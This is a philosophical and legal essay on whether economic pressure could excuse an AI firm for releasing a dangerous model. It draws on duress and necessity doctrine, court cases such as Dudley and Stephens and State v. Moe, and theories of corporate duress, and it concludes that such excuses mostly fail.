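The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that it is unfair to punish people who lacked either the normal capacity to obey the law or a fair opportunity to use that capacity. David Brink and Dana Nelkin have developed this idea into a broader theory of responsibility. *Excuse, justification and collapse* describes Brink's view that people can lack a fair opportunity because they have too little control over themselves, as in serious mental illness, or over their situation, as under duress.

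This account explains why the calm mother is excused better than the Canadian account does. She has full control of herself, but the person threatening her family has left her only terrible options. It also explains why the thief with the magic ring has no excuse, because nothing in his situation prevents him from leaving other people's property alone.

Brink also allows for partial excuses. He calculates culpability by multiplying how wrong an act was by how responsible the agent was for it. Suppose shoplifting scores 10 for wrongness and a firm's gamble with millions of lives scores 1,000. If pressure halved the firm's responsibility, its culpability would be 500, still far more than the 10 of a shoplifter with no excuse.

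It is hard to decide what makes an opportunity fair. We expect ordinary businesses to do the right thing even if it means closing down. Consider a restaurant owner who will lose her restaurant unless she serves a freezer full of chicken that may have gone bad. Most of us would pity her but still think she had a fair opportunity not to serve it. An AI firm would say that a choice between releasing a model and closing down is not a fair one, but it has a better opportunity than she does because it has months to plan, professional advisers and investors it can approach.

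A firm can have a fair opportunity to avoid imposing a risk even if avoiding it would be very expensive. If high cost alone made the opportunity unfair, a firm would have a stronger excuse just because it had more to lose, and the largest companies would have the strongest excuses.

### Ill will and disregard

P. F. Strawson observed in 1962 that we resent people less for the injuries they cause than for the attitudes their conduct shows. If someone steps on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will not feel the same resentment. On this view, an excuse shows that an act expressed no ill will or disregard. On Paulina Sliwa's related account, an excuse shows that the agent's intentions were morally adequate although the act was wrong.

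A bank clerk who hands over the money at gunpoint fits this view well, because nothing about the act suggests that the clerk cares too little about the bank or its customers. Another case from *Excuse, justification and collapse* is harder. A mobster threatens to beat up Janice's son unless she steals expensive equipment from the hospital where she works, and the theft would do much more harm than the beating. Janice has nothing against the patients, but she gives their interests less weight than an impartial person would. Whether this amounts to disregard depends on how much partiality we should allow a parent.

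A firm can disregard other people's safety simply by giving it too little weight, and one that released a risky model to stay solvent would have given it less weight than its own solvency. The firm could still truthfully say that it bore the public no ill will, and it might add that its directors would be in danger too, so they were not treating other people's lives as worth less than their own. But a drunk driver with his own children in the back seat also shares the danger he creates, and few people would count that in his favour.

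Public warnings like those in Anthropic's prospectus are some evidence of good will, because they suggest that a firm takes the danger seriously. But they also make it harder to attribute a dangerous release to carelessness rather than disregard.

### How much courage can people expect?

In *The Logic of Excuses and the Rationality of Emotions*, Gardner (2009) thinks that people who offer excuses are asserting their responsibility for what they did, not casting doubt on it, as he takes Hart and J. L. Austin to hold. They claim to have lived up to what others could reasonably expect of a responsible person. Someone who pleads duress says that her fear was reasonable and that she acted because of it. On his account, fear excuses more readily than greed or envy because these may be just as powerful but are harder to defend.

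When someone acts under duress, the most relevant expectation is that they show courage. Gardner notes in *The Gist of Excuses* that criminal courts often judge actions by standards of character such as courage, carefulness and honesty, and can do so without deciding what the accused is usually like. English courts ask whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have given in to the threat. The test does not require heroism, and a calm defendant can pass it as easily as a terrified one.

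Finkelstein relies even more on character in *Duress*. She argues that people who act under duress can accept responsibility and admit the act was bad, but still deserve no punishment, because they acted from traits we endorse, such as loyalty and prudence. Janice's theft shows loyalty to her son. An AI firm could try to claim prudence, since it was trying to preserve itself. But the prudence people admire in a business is the habit of saving money for a bad year, which does not include endangering strangers to get through one.

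The restaurant owner could reasonably be terrified of losing her livelihood, and we would still expect her to throw the chicken away. The people who run an AI firm may be just as afraid. But they need the courage to lose money, status and years of work, and we expect that courage of ordinary people when the alternative is endangering others. Gardner also agrees with Aristotle that some wrongs are inexcusable. Avoiding bankruptcy by knowingly exposing the public to a serious chance of mass death seems a good candidate.

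### Soldiers, firefighters and AI firms

If an excuse depends on how much courage others can expect of a person, it also depends on that person's role. A bystander who runs from a burning house isn't to blame, but a firefighter who does the same may be. The German Criminal Code withholds its excuse of necessity from people who can be expected to accept a danger because of a special legal relationship. German lawyers apply this rule to soldiers, police officers and firefighters.

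An American judge made a similar point about sailors in *United States v Holmes* (1842). Holmes, a seaman, had helped throw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat after a shipwreck. The judge told the jury that sailors who were not needed to handle the boat had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers, and the jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter.

People in these roles are held to a higher standard partly because they have agreed to it, usually in return for pay, training and authority, and partly because the rest of us rely on them. Gardner suggests a third reason when he judges a person's motivations partly by how well they suit the situations that the person's roles normally bring. A strong urge to run from fire is useful to most people but would make a firefighter bad at the job.

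Some AI firms have presented themselves as guardians against AI risk. OpenAI, for example, made promises in its Charter, and safety concerns were behind Anthropic's founding. Does this oblige such firms to show more courage than other businesses?

A firm can take on a guardian's role without being appointed to it, although it lacks a firefighter's legal duties and chain of command and may call itself responsible only as advertising. Suppose a woman announces on a crowded beach that she is a trained lifeguard and will watch the swimmers. If parents then stop watching their children, she can't later say that she was just another sunbather. Similarly, if employees joined an AI firm, donors funded it or legislators left it alone because it promised to be careful, it has taken on at least part of a guardian's role. It is hard to know how many people relied on such promises, especially in government,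 but OpenAI raised its early donations by appealing to its mission.

A company that promised nothing and openly cared only about profit would not face a lower standard just because it had misled nobody. Gardner's point about motivation applies to that company too. Its business regularly requires it to choose between money and public safety, so its directors need to be less afraid of losing money than the directors of a furniture company do. Even without a special role, it would have to meet the same standard as the restaurant owner.

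A firm in the guardian role would also have to risk less than a firefighter does. We expect firefighters to risk their lives for strangers. A firm that promised to protect the public would have to risk going out of business. Its staff could lose their jobs and its investors could lose their money, but the firm's failure would not normally kill anyone.

### If nobody could expect better, why was the act wrong?

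Accounts based on reasonable expectations face the collapse problem. If it would be unreasonable to expect an agent to resist, it is unclear why giving in was wrong. *Excuse, justification and collapse* illustrates the problem with a witness whom a mobster threatens to slash across the face unless she lies in court. He might not do it, and the police might be able to protect her, but she has children and is frightened, so she lies. She seems to have an excuse for perjury. But we could describe what she did more narrowly, as lying in court under a credible threat that many people would not resist, and say that this is permissible. If we can redescribe every excuse this way, all excuses become very specific justifications.

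A justification for one AI firm's dangerous release would also apply to any other firm in the same financial position.

Austin and Hart's approach avoids mistaking an excuse for a justification, because a person whose fear has overwhelmed her reason is not acting reasonably. But it does not cover people who give in calmly.

Gardner accepts that a person with an excuse is claiming to be justified, but in her emotion rather than her action. For example, someone who reasonably fears an attack might strike unreasonably early. An opponent could object that a reasonable fear is just one that leads to reasonable actions. Gardner answers with an example from the philosopher Robert Adams. Jack, who loves art, is so excited by the cathedral at Chartres that he stays all day, misses dinner and has to drive for hours at night, which he hates. But he would have enjoyed the cathedral much less if he had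 been the sort of person who keeps checking the time, so his enthusiasm was worth having even though it led him to stay too long.

A parent's fear for a child is similar. It makes children much safer, and parents could not easily turn it off on the few occasions when it leads them to do wrong. A founder's fear of insolvency may also be worth having, since it usually makes companies careful with money. But Jack lost only a dinner and some sleep through his enthusiasm. A fear of insolvency strong enough to make a founder risk mass death could do far more harm than it could ever spare the company, so it is much harder to defend.

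Another reply, in *Excuse, justification and collapse*, uses two standards. An act is wrong if an ordinary reasonable person who is impartial and willing to make significant sacrifices would find the reasons decisively against it. We judge culpability by relaxing these assumptions to allow for weaknesses we sympathise with. Janice's theft is wrong because an impartial person would give more weight to the hospital's patients, but she is less culpable because it would be inhumane to expect a mother to be that impartial about her son.

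The article concedes that this does not settle the moral question, because someone could always argue that the reasonable person would have given in too. Sometimes that argument is right. Marcia Baron discusses women who kill violent partners because they have no other way to escape. She thinks it can be condescending to excuse such a woman, as if fear had distorted her judgment, when she may have judged her situation correctly.

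The distinction is easier to maintain in criminal law, because legislators have to write rules for everyone. Erin Kelly argues that such rules must be fairly general to guide people, so they will cover some cases in which full blame would be unfair, and courts need excuses for these. *Excuse, justification and collapse* adds that legislators may have good reasons for a rule that individuals cannot always be expected to care about. Suppose a woman knows she can dispose of chemical waste safely without a permit. Legislators may still refuse to make an exception for safe disposal, because sophisticated companies would exploit it. Disposing of the waste without a permit is then wrong, but she may be less culpable if she gave too little thought to the problems of writing rules for everyone.

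An AI firm could make the same argument about a rule requiring safety tests before every release. It might be confident that its model was safe and think the rule was meant for others. But it has lawyers, and often lobbyists, whose job is to understand why legislators write such rules. It is also the kind of company that legislators worry about when they refuse to make exceptions.

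## Do criminal courts accept economic necessity or economic duress?

Criminal courts have almost always held that a lack of money does not excuse a crime, and they have ruled this way even against people who were hungry. An AI firm may have broken no criminal law, but the courts' reasons can bear on its conduct even where their rulings do not.

### What the two defences require

The textbook section *General Principles* lists five elements of duress at common law, the judge-made law that England shares with America and much of the Commonwealth:

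- Another person threatened to kill or seriously injure the defendant or someone else unless she committed the crime.
- She reasonably believed that the threat was genuine.
- The threat was "present, imminent, and impending" when she acted.
- She had no reasonable escape except to comply.
- She was not at fault for exposing herself to the threat.

Duress is not a defence to murder. A threat of economic hardship, property damage or a ruined reputation does not qualify as duress.

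English law sets the same threshold. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), every authority that recognised duress involved a threat of death or serious injury. The person making the threat must also have told the defendant to commit the crime. In *R v Cole* (1994), a loan shark threatened Cole and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt, and Cole robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal rejected his plea of duress because the loan shark had told him to repay the debt, not to commit a robbery. An AI firm's creditors also demand only payment, and they do not threaten violence.

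Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code is more generous, because the threat need not be deadly or imminent. But it must still be a threat of "unlawful force" against a person that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* mentions a chiropractor who said he had filed false medical claims because a gangster would otherwise have killed him. If a landlord had threatened to evict him instead, he could not have pleaded duress, however badly he needed the premises.

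A defendant can plead necessity without having been threatened by another person. English courts accept necessity mostly as "duress of circumstances", where the danger comes from the situation, but they still require a danger of death or serious injury. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code is broader. Its first subsection, quoted in *Is There a Common Law Necessity Defense in Federal Criminal Law?* (Schwartz, 2008), justifies conduct that the defendant believes necessary to avoid "a harm or evil", provided that this harm is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent and the legislature has not ruled out the defence. This wording does not exclude financial harm. However, the judge or jury decides which harm is greater (*Understanding Criminal Law*, 2022, section *Model Penal Code*), so a defendant cannot rely on his own valuation.

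In *R. v. Leatherbarrow* (2010), the Territorial Court of Yukon traces Canada's three-part test for necessity through *Perka* and *Latimer*. The defendant must have faced imminent peril, must have had no reasonable legal alternative, and must not have caused harm out of proportion to the harm avoided. In *Perka*, Dickson illustrated the last requirement with Fletcher's example of someone who blows up a city to avoid a broken finger.

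In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Robert Latimer's murder conviction for killing his severely disabled daughter to end her pain. It agreed with the trial judge's decision to keep the necessity defence from the jury, because Latimer failed all three parts of the test. The Court accepted that the girl was in pain, but found that her pain was continuous and did not amount to an emergency.

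German law has no separate rule for duress. *Duress by threats in German law* explains that a threat counts as a form of necessity because the source of the danger is irrelevant. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an act that averts a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest, if the protected interest substantially outweighs the one harmed. Section 35 excuses an act that fails this balancing test, but only if the defendant was protecting the life, limb or liberty of himself, a relative or someone close to him.

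| Defence | Type | Danger required | Can a financial loss qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code 3.02 | Justification | Any "harm or evil" | Possibly, if it is the greater harm |
| German Code, section 34 | Justification | Any legal interest, including property | Yes, if it substantially outweighs the interest harmed |
| Model Penal Code 2.09 | Excuse | Unlawful force against a person | No |
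| English duress | Excuse | Death or serious injury | No |
| English duress of circumstances | Excuse | Death or serious injury | No |
| Canadian necessity | Excuse | Imminent peril | The wording does not rule it out |
| German Code, section 35 | Excuse | Life, limb or liberty | No |

Most of these rules let defendants rely on financial reasons only to argue that the act was right. Defendants who concede that the act was wrong but ask to be excused must usually have feared for someone's physical safety or liberty. An AI firm that says it had no real choice because it was running out of cash is asking to be excused for financial reasons, which most of these rules don't allow.

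The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) shows that a legal system can accept economic necessity as an excuse. Article 18 covers immediate danger to property as well as to life. A defendant commits no offence if nobody could reasonably have expected him to give up what was in danger, and otherwise he receives a reduced penalty. This would help an AI firm little, because it would have to argue that nobody could reasonably expect it to lose its money rather than endanger the public. Neither the firm nor the restaurant owner with the suspect chicken could win that argument.

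### Hunger and homelessness

The leading cases involve people far more desperate than any company. In 1884 four crew members of the yacht *Mignonette* were adrift in an open boat with no water and no food except two tins of turnips. On the twentieth day Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the ship's boy, Richard Parker, and they and a third man ate him. A passing ship picked up the survivors four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he was so weak he was likely to have died before them. It left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder.

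In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the Queen's Bench Division held that the killing was murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that the temptation had been terrible and admitted that judges must often set up "standards we cannot reach ourselves". But he asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?", and thought it dangerous to let the person who benefits from a killing decide whether it was necessary. He pointed out that the men had picked the weakest person in the boat. He left any mercy to the Crown. The case note *R v Dudley and Stephens* records that the court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown pardoned them and they served six months in prison.

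A firm that releases a risky model in order to survive judges its own necessity, as Dudley and Stephens did. It estimates the danger to itself and to the public, then decides which matters more. Dudley and Stephens were certain to kill the boy, whereas the firm's model may harm nobody, which counts in the firm's favour. But the firm has less at stake than they did, because it risks going out of business rather than dying. Like the boy, the people it endangers have no say in the decision.

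Coleridge's judgment also discusses theft by the starving. Francis Bacon had written that a man who steals food to satisfy his present hunger commits no larceny, and the jurists Grotius and Pufendorf took a similar view. Coleridge preferred the view of Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, who said that in England such a theft was a felony punishable by death.

An American court faced this question during the Depression. On 3 September 1932, a crowd of unemployed people in Anacortes, Washington, marched to demand a larger flour allowance from the Red Cross. The chairman of the relief committee told them this was impossible. Between forty and seventy-five of them then went into a grocery store, and many took food. When the manager locked the door, two of the men, Moe and Trafton, threatened him until he opened it. Prosecutors charged four men with grand larceny and riot, and the trial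 judge refused to hear evidence about poverty in the county.

In *State v. Moe* (1933), the Washington Supreme Court upheld three convictions and cleared a fourth man, who had merely stood by. Justice Blake wrote that "economic necessity has never been accepted as a defense to a criminal charge," because accepting it would let individuals take the law into their own hands. He added that hardship could at most reduce the punishment.

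In the civil case *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), a London council sued to recover houses that had been empty before homeless squatters moved in. Lord Denning sympathised with the squatters, who had entered peacefully. He accepted that people may damage property to save lives, and cited an old case in which a ferry passenger threw another man's casket overboard in a storm. But he said that if homelessness were a defence to trespass, "no one's house could be safe", because some people would imagine a need and others would invent one. The squatters' need was also "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs", not a sudden emergency. Lord Justice Edmund Davies warned that necessity could easily become "simply a mask for anarchy", a phrase that Dickson repeated in *Perka*.

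Both of the court's worries apply to AI firms. Their need for money is long-standing. Since at least 2019, for example, OpenAI has been looking for much more capital than it had. A firm could also exaggerate its need, and outsiders would struggle to check.

### A business that could not pay its taxes

Jack Easterday ran a chain of nursing homes in Northern California. The law required his companies to withhold tax from employees' wages and pass it on to the government. Between 1998 and 2005 they owed about $44.9 million in payroll taxes and paid only $26.0 million. Easterday reported the debts accurately and cooperated with the tax authorities, but he kept using the money to pay other bills so the homes could stay open. His witnesses testified that the business had lost more than $20 million.

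A precedent supported him. In *United States v Poll* (1975), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled for a taxpayer whose company lacked the cash to pay. It held that prosecutors had to prove that the taxpayer had the money when the tax fell due, or that he had deliberately and without justification put himself in a position where he did not. But *Poll* did not treat hardship as an excuse. The offence requires a "willful" failure to pay, and the argument was that someone without the money has not willfully failed to pay, so an element of the crime is missing.

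In *United States v. Easterday* (2009), the Ninth Circuit abandoned the rule from *Poll* and upheld Easterday's conviction on 107 counts and his 30-month prison sentence. Since *Poll*, the Supreme Court had held that people act willfully in tax cases if they intentionally violate a legal duty they know about, whatever their motive. The majority also thought that a defence of poverty defied common sense, because a taxpayer could escape liability by spending everything before the tax was due. It cited an earlier case in which an employer's decision to pay wages instead of the tax showed that he had acted voluntarily. The dissenting judge agreed that *Poll* was bad law and objected only that a three-judge panel could not overrule it. *Willfully Defined*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, still follows *Easterday*.

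Easterday then asked the Supreme Court to consider a necessity defence. The Department of Justice replied in its opposing brief, *Easterday v. United States* (2009), that no appeals court allowed one for this crime. It acknowledged that the rules for civil penalties are more lenient. Taxpayers can avoid those penalties if they took ordinary business care to provide for the tax but still either could not pay it or would have suffered undue hardship by paying on time. The department thought Easterday would have failed this test too, because he offered no evidence of such care and claimed only that he could use the tax money to keep his business running.

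This is probably the most a struggling business can hope for from the tax rules. Firms that planned carefully and then had bad luck can avoid a penalty, but they still owe the tax. Easterday had in effect made the government finance his nursing homes. A firm that skips safety work to save cash similarly makes the public help finance it, but the public does so by bearing a risk, not by lending money that the firm could later repay with interest.

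A business that polluted or neglected safety because it was short of money might have a better chance under section 34 of the German Code, which protects property and other legal interests. Suppose a factory cannot afford to repair its treatment plant, and discharges untreated waste for a month instead of closing and dismissing 300 workers. It could argue that it was protecting the business and their jobs. It would have to show that the danger was present and could not be averted in any other way, that what it saved substantially outweighed the damage to the river, and that polluting was an adequate means of saving it. This is arguable if the damage was slight, but hopeless if the waste got into a town's drinking water. A factory that won would have shown that it did the right thing, so its case would not help an AI firm that admits it was wrong to release its system.

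### Why contract law accepts economic duress

Contract law now recognises economic duress, so a company that gives in to illegitimate commercial pressure can sometimes escape the resulting contract. Chapman (2012), in *Canadian Contractual Duress and Criminal Duress*, quotes a 1642 list by Lord Coke, under which people could avoid a contract if they had feared death, maiming or imprisonment. A threat to burn their houses or take their goods was not enough, because they could sue for damages afterwards. Courts later accepted threats to goods and then economic duress, while the criminal defence narrowed until, in Chapman's view, it hardly ever succeeded. Chapman wants a more flexible criminal defence, but is concerned with people who face overt threats to their person, not with companies short of money.

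Criminal law and contract law treat duress differently mainly because of who loses when the plea succeeds. In *Cumming v Ince* (1847), which Chapman describes, two daughters had put their mother in a private asylum and offered not to pursue a finding of lunacy if she signed over certain title deeds. The court held that the agreement did not bind her, so the daughters lost only what they had gained by frightening her.

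Suppose a cloud company threatens, in breach of its contract, to cut off an AI firm's computing on the eve of a launch unless the firm agrees to pay double. If a court later cancels the new price, the cloud company loses money it should never have had. But if the firm cuts its safety tests to afford the new price and the model injures someone, the firm may have a strong complaint against the cloud company but has none against the injured person. If the pressure excused the firm, the criminal law would protect strangers less whenever two companies had a dispute over money.

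Ordinary duress also lets harm fall on strangers, as when a gunman forces a driver through a red light. But courts accept it only when the defendant acted to spare someone death or serious injury, and not even then if the charge is murder. Coke's reason for excluding threats to property also makes more sense in criminal law than it did in contract. A firm under unlawful financial pressure can obey the law, take the loss and sue for the money. That option is little help to a firm that would go bankrupt before the trial, but a person whom the gunman shoots doesn't have it at all.

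Schwartz explains necessity as a substitute for a bargain. A hiker who breaks into a cabin during a snowstorm cannot negotiate with the absent owner, but the two would have reached an agreement if they could. An AI firm cannot negotiate with everyone it puts at risk either, but to use this argument it would have to show that those people would have agreed. Most would presumably want more than the firm's survival in return for accepting a chance of catastrophe.

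### Is the rule too harsh?

The courts' rule is hard on people who have nothing. Denning said that the hungry and homeless must trust "the charitable and the good" to relieve their distress. The crowd in Anacortes had asked a charity for more food that same afternoon, and the charity had refused. The Western Worker's *Starving Workers Take Groceries in Anacortes* (1932), a Communist newspaper's report that plainly sides with the defendants, says that the only food relief until then had been 24 pounds of flour per family every 20 days. The Washington State Legislature, which was not on the rioters' side, declared an emergency in 1933 because so many residents lacked, or might soon lack, "the necessaries of life".

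The rule also looks inconsistent. English law may excuse a driver who speeds away from people trying to injure him, but not a starving man who takes a loaf of bread, although both fear physical harm. The phrase "economic necessity" describes why the starving man has no food, but hunger is just as dangerous whatever caused it. According to the official commentary on Hawaii's duress statute, the criminal law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Most people would surely steal bread before they let their children starve. A lighter sentence, the only relief available under *Moe*, still leaves such a parent with a criminal record.

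This criticism seems right about the destitute, but it gives a company little help. It is persuasive because courts have treated a danger to life as if it were only a shortage of money, which is what a company's insolvency really is. A company cannot go hungry, and although its employees could in principle, most of them can look for other work. The harms to other people differ just as much. Prosecutors in Anacortes had to prove that the crowd took groceries worth more than $25 in total, a loss that anyone could have repaid, whereas a catastrophic AI accident would cause deaths that could not be compensated for.

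A company's money troubles can endanger lives if people depend on its services. Easterday's nursing homes presumably had frail residents for whom a sudden closure would have been dangerous. A plea on their behalf would have been much more sympathetic than one on behalf of the business. But he would have been arguing that keeping the homes open was the lesser evil, and he would have had to show that the residents had nowhere else to go.

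### When a firm has broken no law

All these defendants had broken a law or violated someone's legal rights. Much AI development does neither, so a firm that releases a dangerous model may never need a defence in court. The cases cannot settle whether such a firm is liable, but they can still help us judge it morally, to the extent that the courts' reasons are moral.

Some of the reasons have more to do with how courts work than with whether the defendant was to blame. Dickson did not want judges to second-guess the legislature, but this worry does not arise if the legislature has never addressed the risk. Denning feared that accepting a true claim of necessity would invite false ones. That is a reason for a strict rule, but it does not show that any particular squatter was to blame. Someone who knew how desperate a squatter was could excuse her and still agree that the court had to evict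 her. An AI firm that could prove its need might ask to be excused in the same way.

Coleridge's objection also applies outside court. A firm about to fail is badly placed to judge whether its rescue justifies endangering other people, even if no statute forbids doing so. If anything, the lack of a statute makes the problem worse. In aviation or medicine, a regulator with no stake in the company's survival has usually limited the risks the company may take. Where no such limits exist for AI, the firm that needs the money also decides how much risk is acceptable.

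## Can a company itself be under duress?

Nearly all the defendants in the cases on hunger, debt and threats were people. An AI firm is a company, which has no body or family that anyone could threaten. Even if financial pressure could excuse a person, it might not excuse a company.

### Whose excuse is it?

Philosophers call an organisation a group agent if it forms beliefs and makes decisions that are distinct from those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit use majority voting to show how this difference can arise. Suppose a company's policy is to delay a release if the danger is serious and a delay would reduce it, and its three directors vote separately on whether each condition is met.

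| | Is the danger serious? | Would a delay reduce it? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each of the first two questions, so the policy requires a delay, although two of the three directors think the company should not delay. The delay is the company's decision, and we cannot explain it by saying that most directors wanted it.

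If a company can make decisions that its directors oppose, its blame may differ from theirs. Suppose its AI model causes deaths. If the executives have an excuse but the company does not, the company may still owe a fine and an apology. If only the company has an excuse, the executives cannot use it as their own. If both have an excuse, neither is to blame for the deaths.

The business ethicist Patricia Werhane had a similar worry, that "individuals AND corporations are let off" unless we can hold companies morally responsible. Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, quote her to illustrate a bad habit among theorists, who start by wanting to hold companies responsible and then look for a theory that allows it. We could fall into the same habit with excuses if we decided, for convenience, that companies have intentions, so that we can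 blame them, but no fears, so that we never have to excuse them.

### Rich's argument

Rich (2018) argues in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?* that a company can be under duress, though only rarely. She starts from the view that duress excuses people because of their fear. On this view, someone who gives poison to a murderous government may have an excuse if he is terrified for his child, but has none if he felt no fear and concluded that his child's life was worth more than those of thousands of strangers.

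This starting point is open to doubt. The mother whose training controls her fear seems to deserve an excuse too. If threats excuse people by taking away their fair opportunity to do otherwise, a company might have an excuse without feeling anything. Even so, Rich's argument shows what a company that pleaded fear would have to prove.

Rich then argues that a company's fear is built from the fear of its members. List and Pettit accept that a company can want to make a profit, and she sees no reason why it should be able to want things but not fear them. She imagines a company called We Love This, whose three members promote only what they love. By their criteria, they love a film actor if they are happy to see him, sad when he goes, and wish him well. Each member meets a different two of these conditions, so each condition is met by a majority. The company therefore loves the actor, although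 no member does.

Rich admits that companies seldom vote on their feelings. More often, a feeling becomes the company's by affecting what the company does. If directors are so angry with a competitor that they spend the whole year's marketing budget on one advertisement ridiculing it, the company has acted in anger, even if no one mentioned being angry.

Because people on the same board can have different motives, Rich asks whether fear was the dominant one. In two of her examples, a five-member board votes on selling weapons to a criminal gang:

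- At Guns Ltd., two directors want the sale and three oppose it. The gang kidnaps the child of one opponent, who changes his vote, and the board approves the sale by three votes to two.
- At The Right Guns, only one director wants the sale. The gang kidnaps relatives of two of the four opponents. Both change their votes, and the board again approves the sale by three to two.

Neither company would have sold the weapons without the kidnapping. But at Guns Ltd., two of the three people who voted for the sale did so out of greed, so Rich denies that the company acted under duress. At The Right Guns, two of the three voted for it out of fear, and she thinks that company did act out of fear.

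Rich draws a similar line for individuals. In Rich's example, Judy has always wanted to take part in a robbery and has almost decided to join one when her accomplice threatens to stab her. The threat scares her, but it isn't her main reason for agreeing, so she has no defence.

### A higher standard for companies

Rich would not excuse even The Right Guns, because she holds companies to a higher standard than individuals. People chose to create the company, and so took responsibility for how it behaves. The state also gives companies privileges, such as limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they invested. Finally, members whom nobody has threatened can still resist. Two directors of The Right Guns voted against the sale but then went along with it. Rich thinks they should have done more to stop it, if necessary by going outside the board's voting procedures.

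The argument from choice needs some defence, because parents also choose to have children, and we don't deny those children excuses when they grow up. In her doctoral thesis, *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, Rich (2016) replies that founders have more control over a company's moral character than parents have over a child's, and that people can dissolve a company without ending a life. Limited liability seems especially relevant to AI firms, because a catastrophe could cost the public far more than investors had put in. People who accept that protection have little reason to complain if the state expects more of their company.

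A company meets this standard only if fear took hold of most of the people in charge of the decision, who need not be senior. Suppose someone threatens all the workers in a factory one night, and they hand over explosives that they know he will use to blow up an empty building. Rich thinks their fear would probably excuse the whole company, because nobody else was there to decide.

Rich's real example is IG Farben, a German chemical conglomerate that used slave labour from concentration camps and tested poisons on prisoners. It was the main owner of the company that supplied much of the Zyklon B for the gas chambers. At their trial after the war, its directors said they had feared for themselves and their families. By Rich's account, the court accepted this excuse for most of the crimes, under the name of necessity, but rejected it for their decision to build a factory next to Auschwitz,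 which gave them easier access to slave labour. Rich argues that where fear is so widespread, it should excuse the company too.

The IG Farben case gives Rich's theory only limited support. The court tried the directors, so it did not rule on whether the company had an excuse. Rich thinks the danger to the directors was probably real, but she does not try to establish it. The Auschwitz factory also shows how narrow such an excuse is, because the directors could not blame the regime for what they did on their own initiative. Similarly, an AI firm could not blame its investors for a risk they had never pressed it to take.

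### Fear for the company

In all these examples, people fear for human lives. When an AI firm is running out of money, the threat is to the firm's own survival, and Rich considers this kind of threat in her thesis. One of her imaginary companies falsifies its financial reports because its creditors have threatened to call in all their loans at once and bankrupt it. Another faces a takeover by a private equity firm that will sell the company's assets and dismiss most of its 3,000 employees.

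Rich accepts that some fear for a company's survival is natural, and even part of looking after it well. But she concludes that neither a company nor an individual can ever plead duress because a company's existence is threatened. A company is not alive, and although mass dismissals may leave people hungry, they are not the physical harm that duress requires. She considers the objection that the law lets people use some force to protect their property, and replies that people are supposed to resist the fear of losing a company.

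The hardest case for Rich is a charity that saves lives and can avoid a ruinous lawsuit only by paying a bribe. People will die if it closes. Rich still thinks that its staff should not feel the blinding fear they would feel if someone pointed a gun at their child. The charity might be able to argue that the bribe was the lesser evil, but that would be a justification rather than an excuse.

Rich is unusually sympathetic to claims of corporate duress, but she rejects the plea an AI firm would most naturally make. Her conclusion requires only that losing a company be less terrible than losing a person, so a company's survival can still have value.

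### Can a company feel anything?

Other writers think the argument fails much earlier, because companies have no feelings. In *‘The Government Should be Ashamed’*, Collins separates the sensation of an emotion from the judgments, goals and intentions that go with it. A government can judge that it was wrong to invade a country, aim never to do so again, and intend to check its facts better, but only its members can feel a pang of remorse. By the same reasoning, a company can judge that it is in danger and plan its escape, but only its people can be frightened. According to Rich, the legal theorist Andrew Simester concludes that groups cannot plead duress.

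Rich agrees that the sensations occur only in individuals. But a company's knowledge and desire for profit also exist only in people's minds, and we still attribute those to the company. She asks what motivated the company if the directors acted from fear and the company did not. One possible answer is that a director's motive can decide a vote without becoming the company's motive. If a rival bribes one director to swing a vote, we would not say the company acted because it wanted the bribe.

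Collins comes closer to Rich in a later paper, *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, which argues that a member's feeling belongs to the group if she has it within and because of her role, while performing that role, and from the group's point of view. For example, an academic who doesn't personally care about rankings may feel humiliated as a member of her university when it drops in them, and on Collins's view that humiliation is the university's. Hunger usually fails this test because few jobs require it. Rich disagrees, and thinks that if hungry directors approve a crime to get to lunch sooner, their hunger is part of the company's state of mind.

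Collins does not discuss duress, but under her test, the fear of a director whose child is held by a gang does not belong to the company, because the director is afraid as a parent. Fear of insolvency may well belong to the company, because the director feels it as a director. The fear most plausibly attributed to the company is therefore fear for the company itself, which Rich thinks cannot excuse anyone.

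Companies may have other excuses that do not depend on feelings. Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Puzzling About State Excuses as an Instance of Group Excuses*, concludes that states may have some excuses, though not quite the same ones as individuals, and calls for a systematic discussion of group excuses. As Rich describes his view, a state cannot plead fear, but it can plead a mistake of fact, even one its officials made because of their emotions. Brown, in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, develops an account of how ignorance can excuse a group, such as a government that did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was. An AI firm could use this excuse for a danger it had no way of discovering, but not for one it missed because it had saved money on testing.

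A firm might instead complain that a moral obligation is too demanding. Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, argues that no obligation can be too demanding for a business or a state. Such complaints are really claims that the organisation cannot do what is required or that doing it would burden third parties. An AI firm can usually delay a release, so it would have to point to the burden on others, such as customers who depend on its products.

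### Executives and employees

Rich treats it as uncontroversial that an individual can plead duress for a crime committed on an employer's behalf. But courts accept only threats of violence as grounds for duress, so fear of dismissal or of losing shares is not a defence for an executive, researcher or director.

Everyday morality accepts a wider range of excuses. *The Power of Excuses* lists tiredness, stress, poverty and a looming work deadline alongside duress. Suppose a junior tester's manager tells her to approve a safety test that she thinks is incomplete. She supports two children and would lose her home if she lost her job. If she refused, the manager could ask a colleague to approve the test instead. Most people would blame her much less than they would blame the manager.

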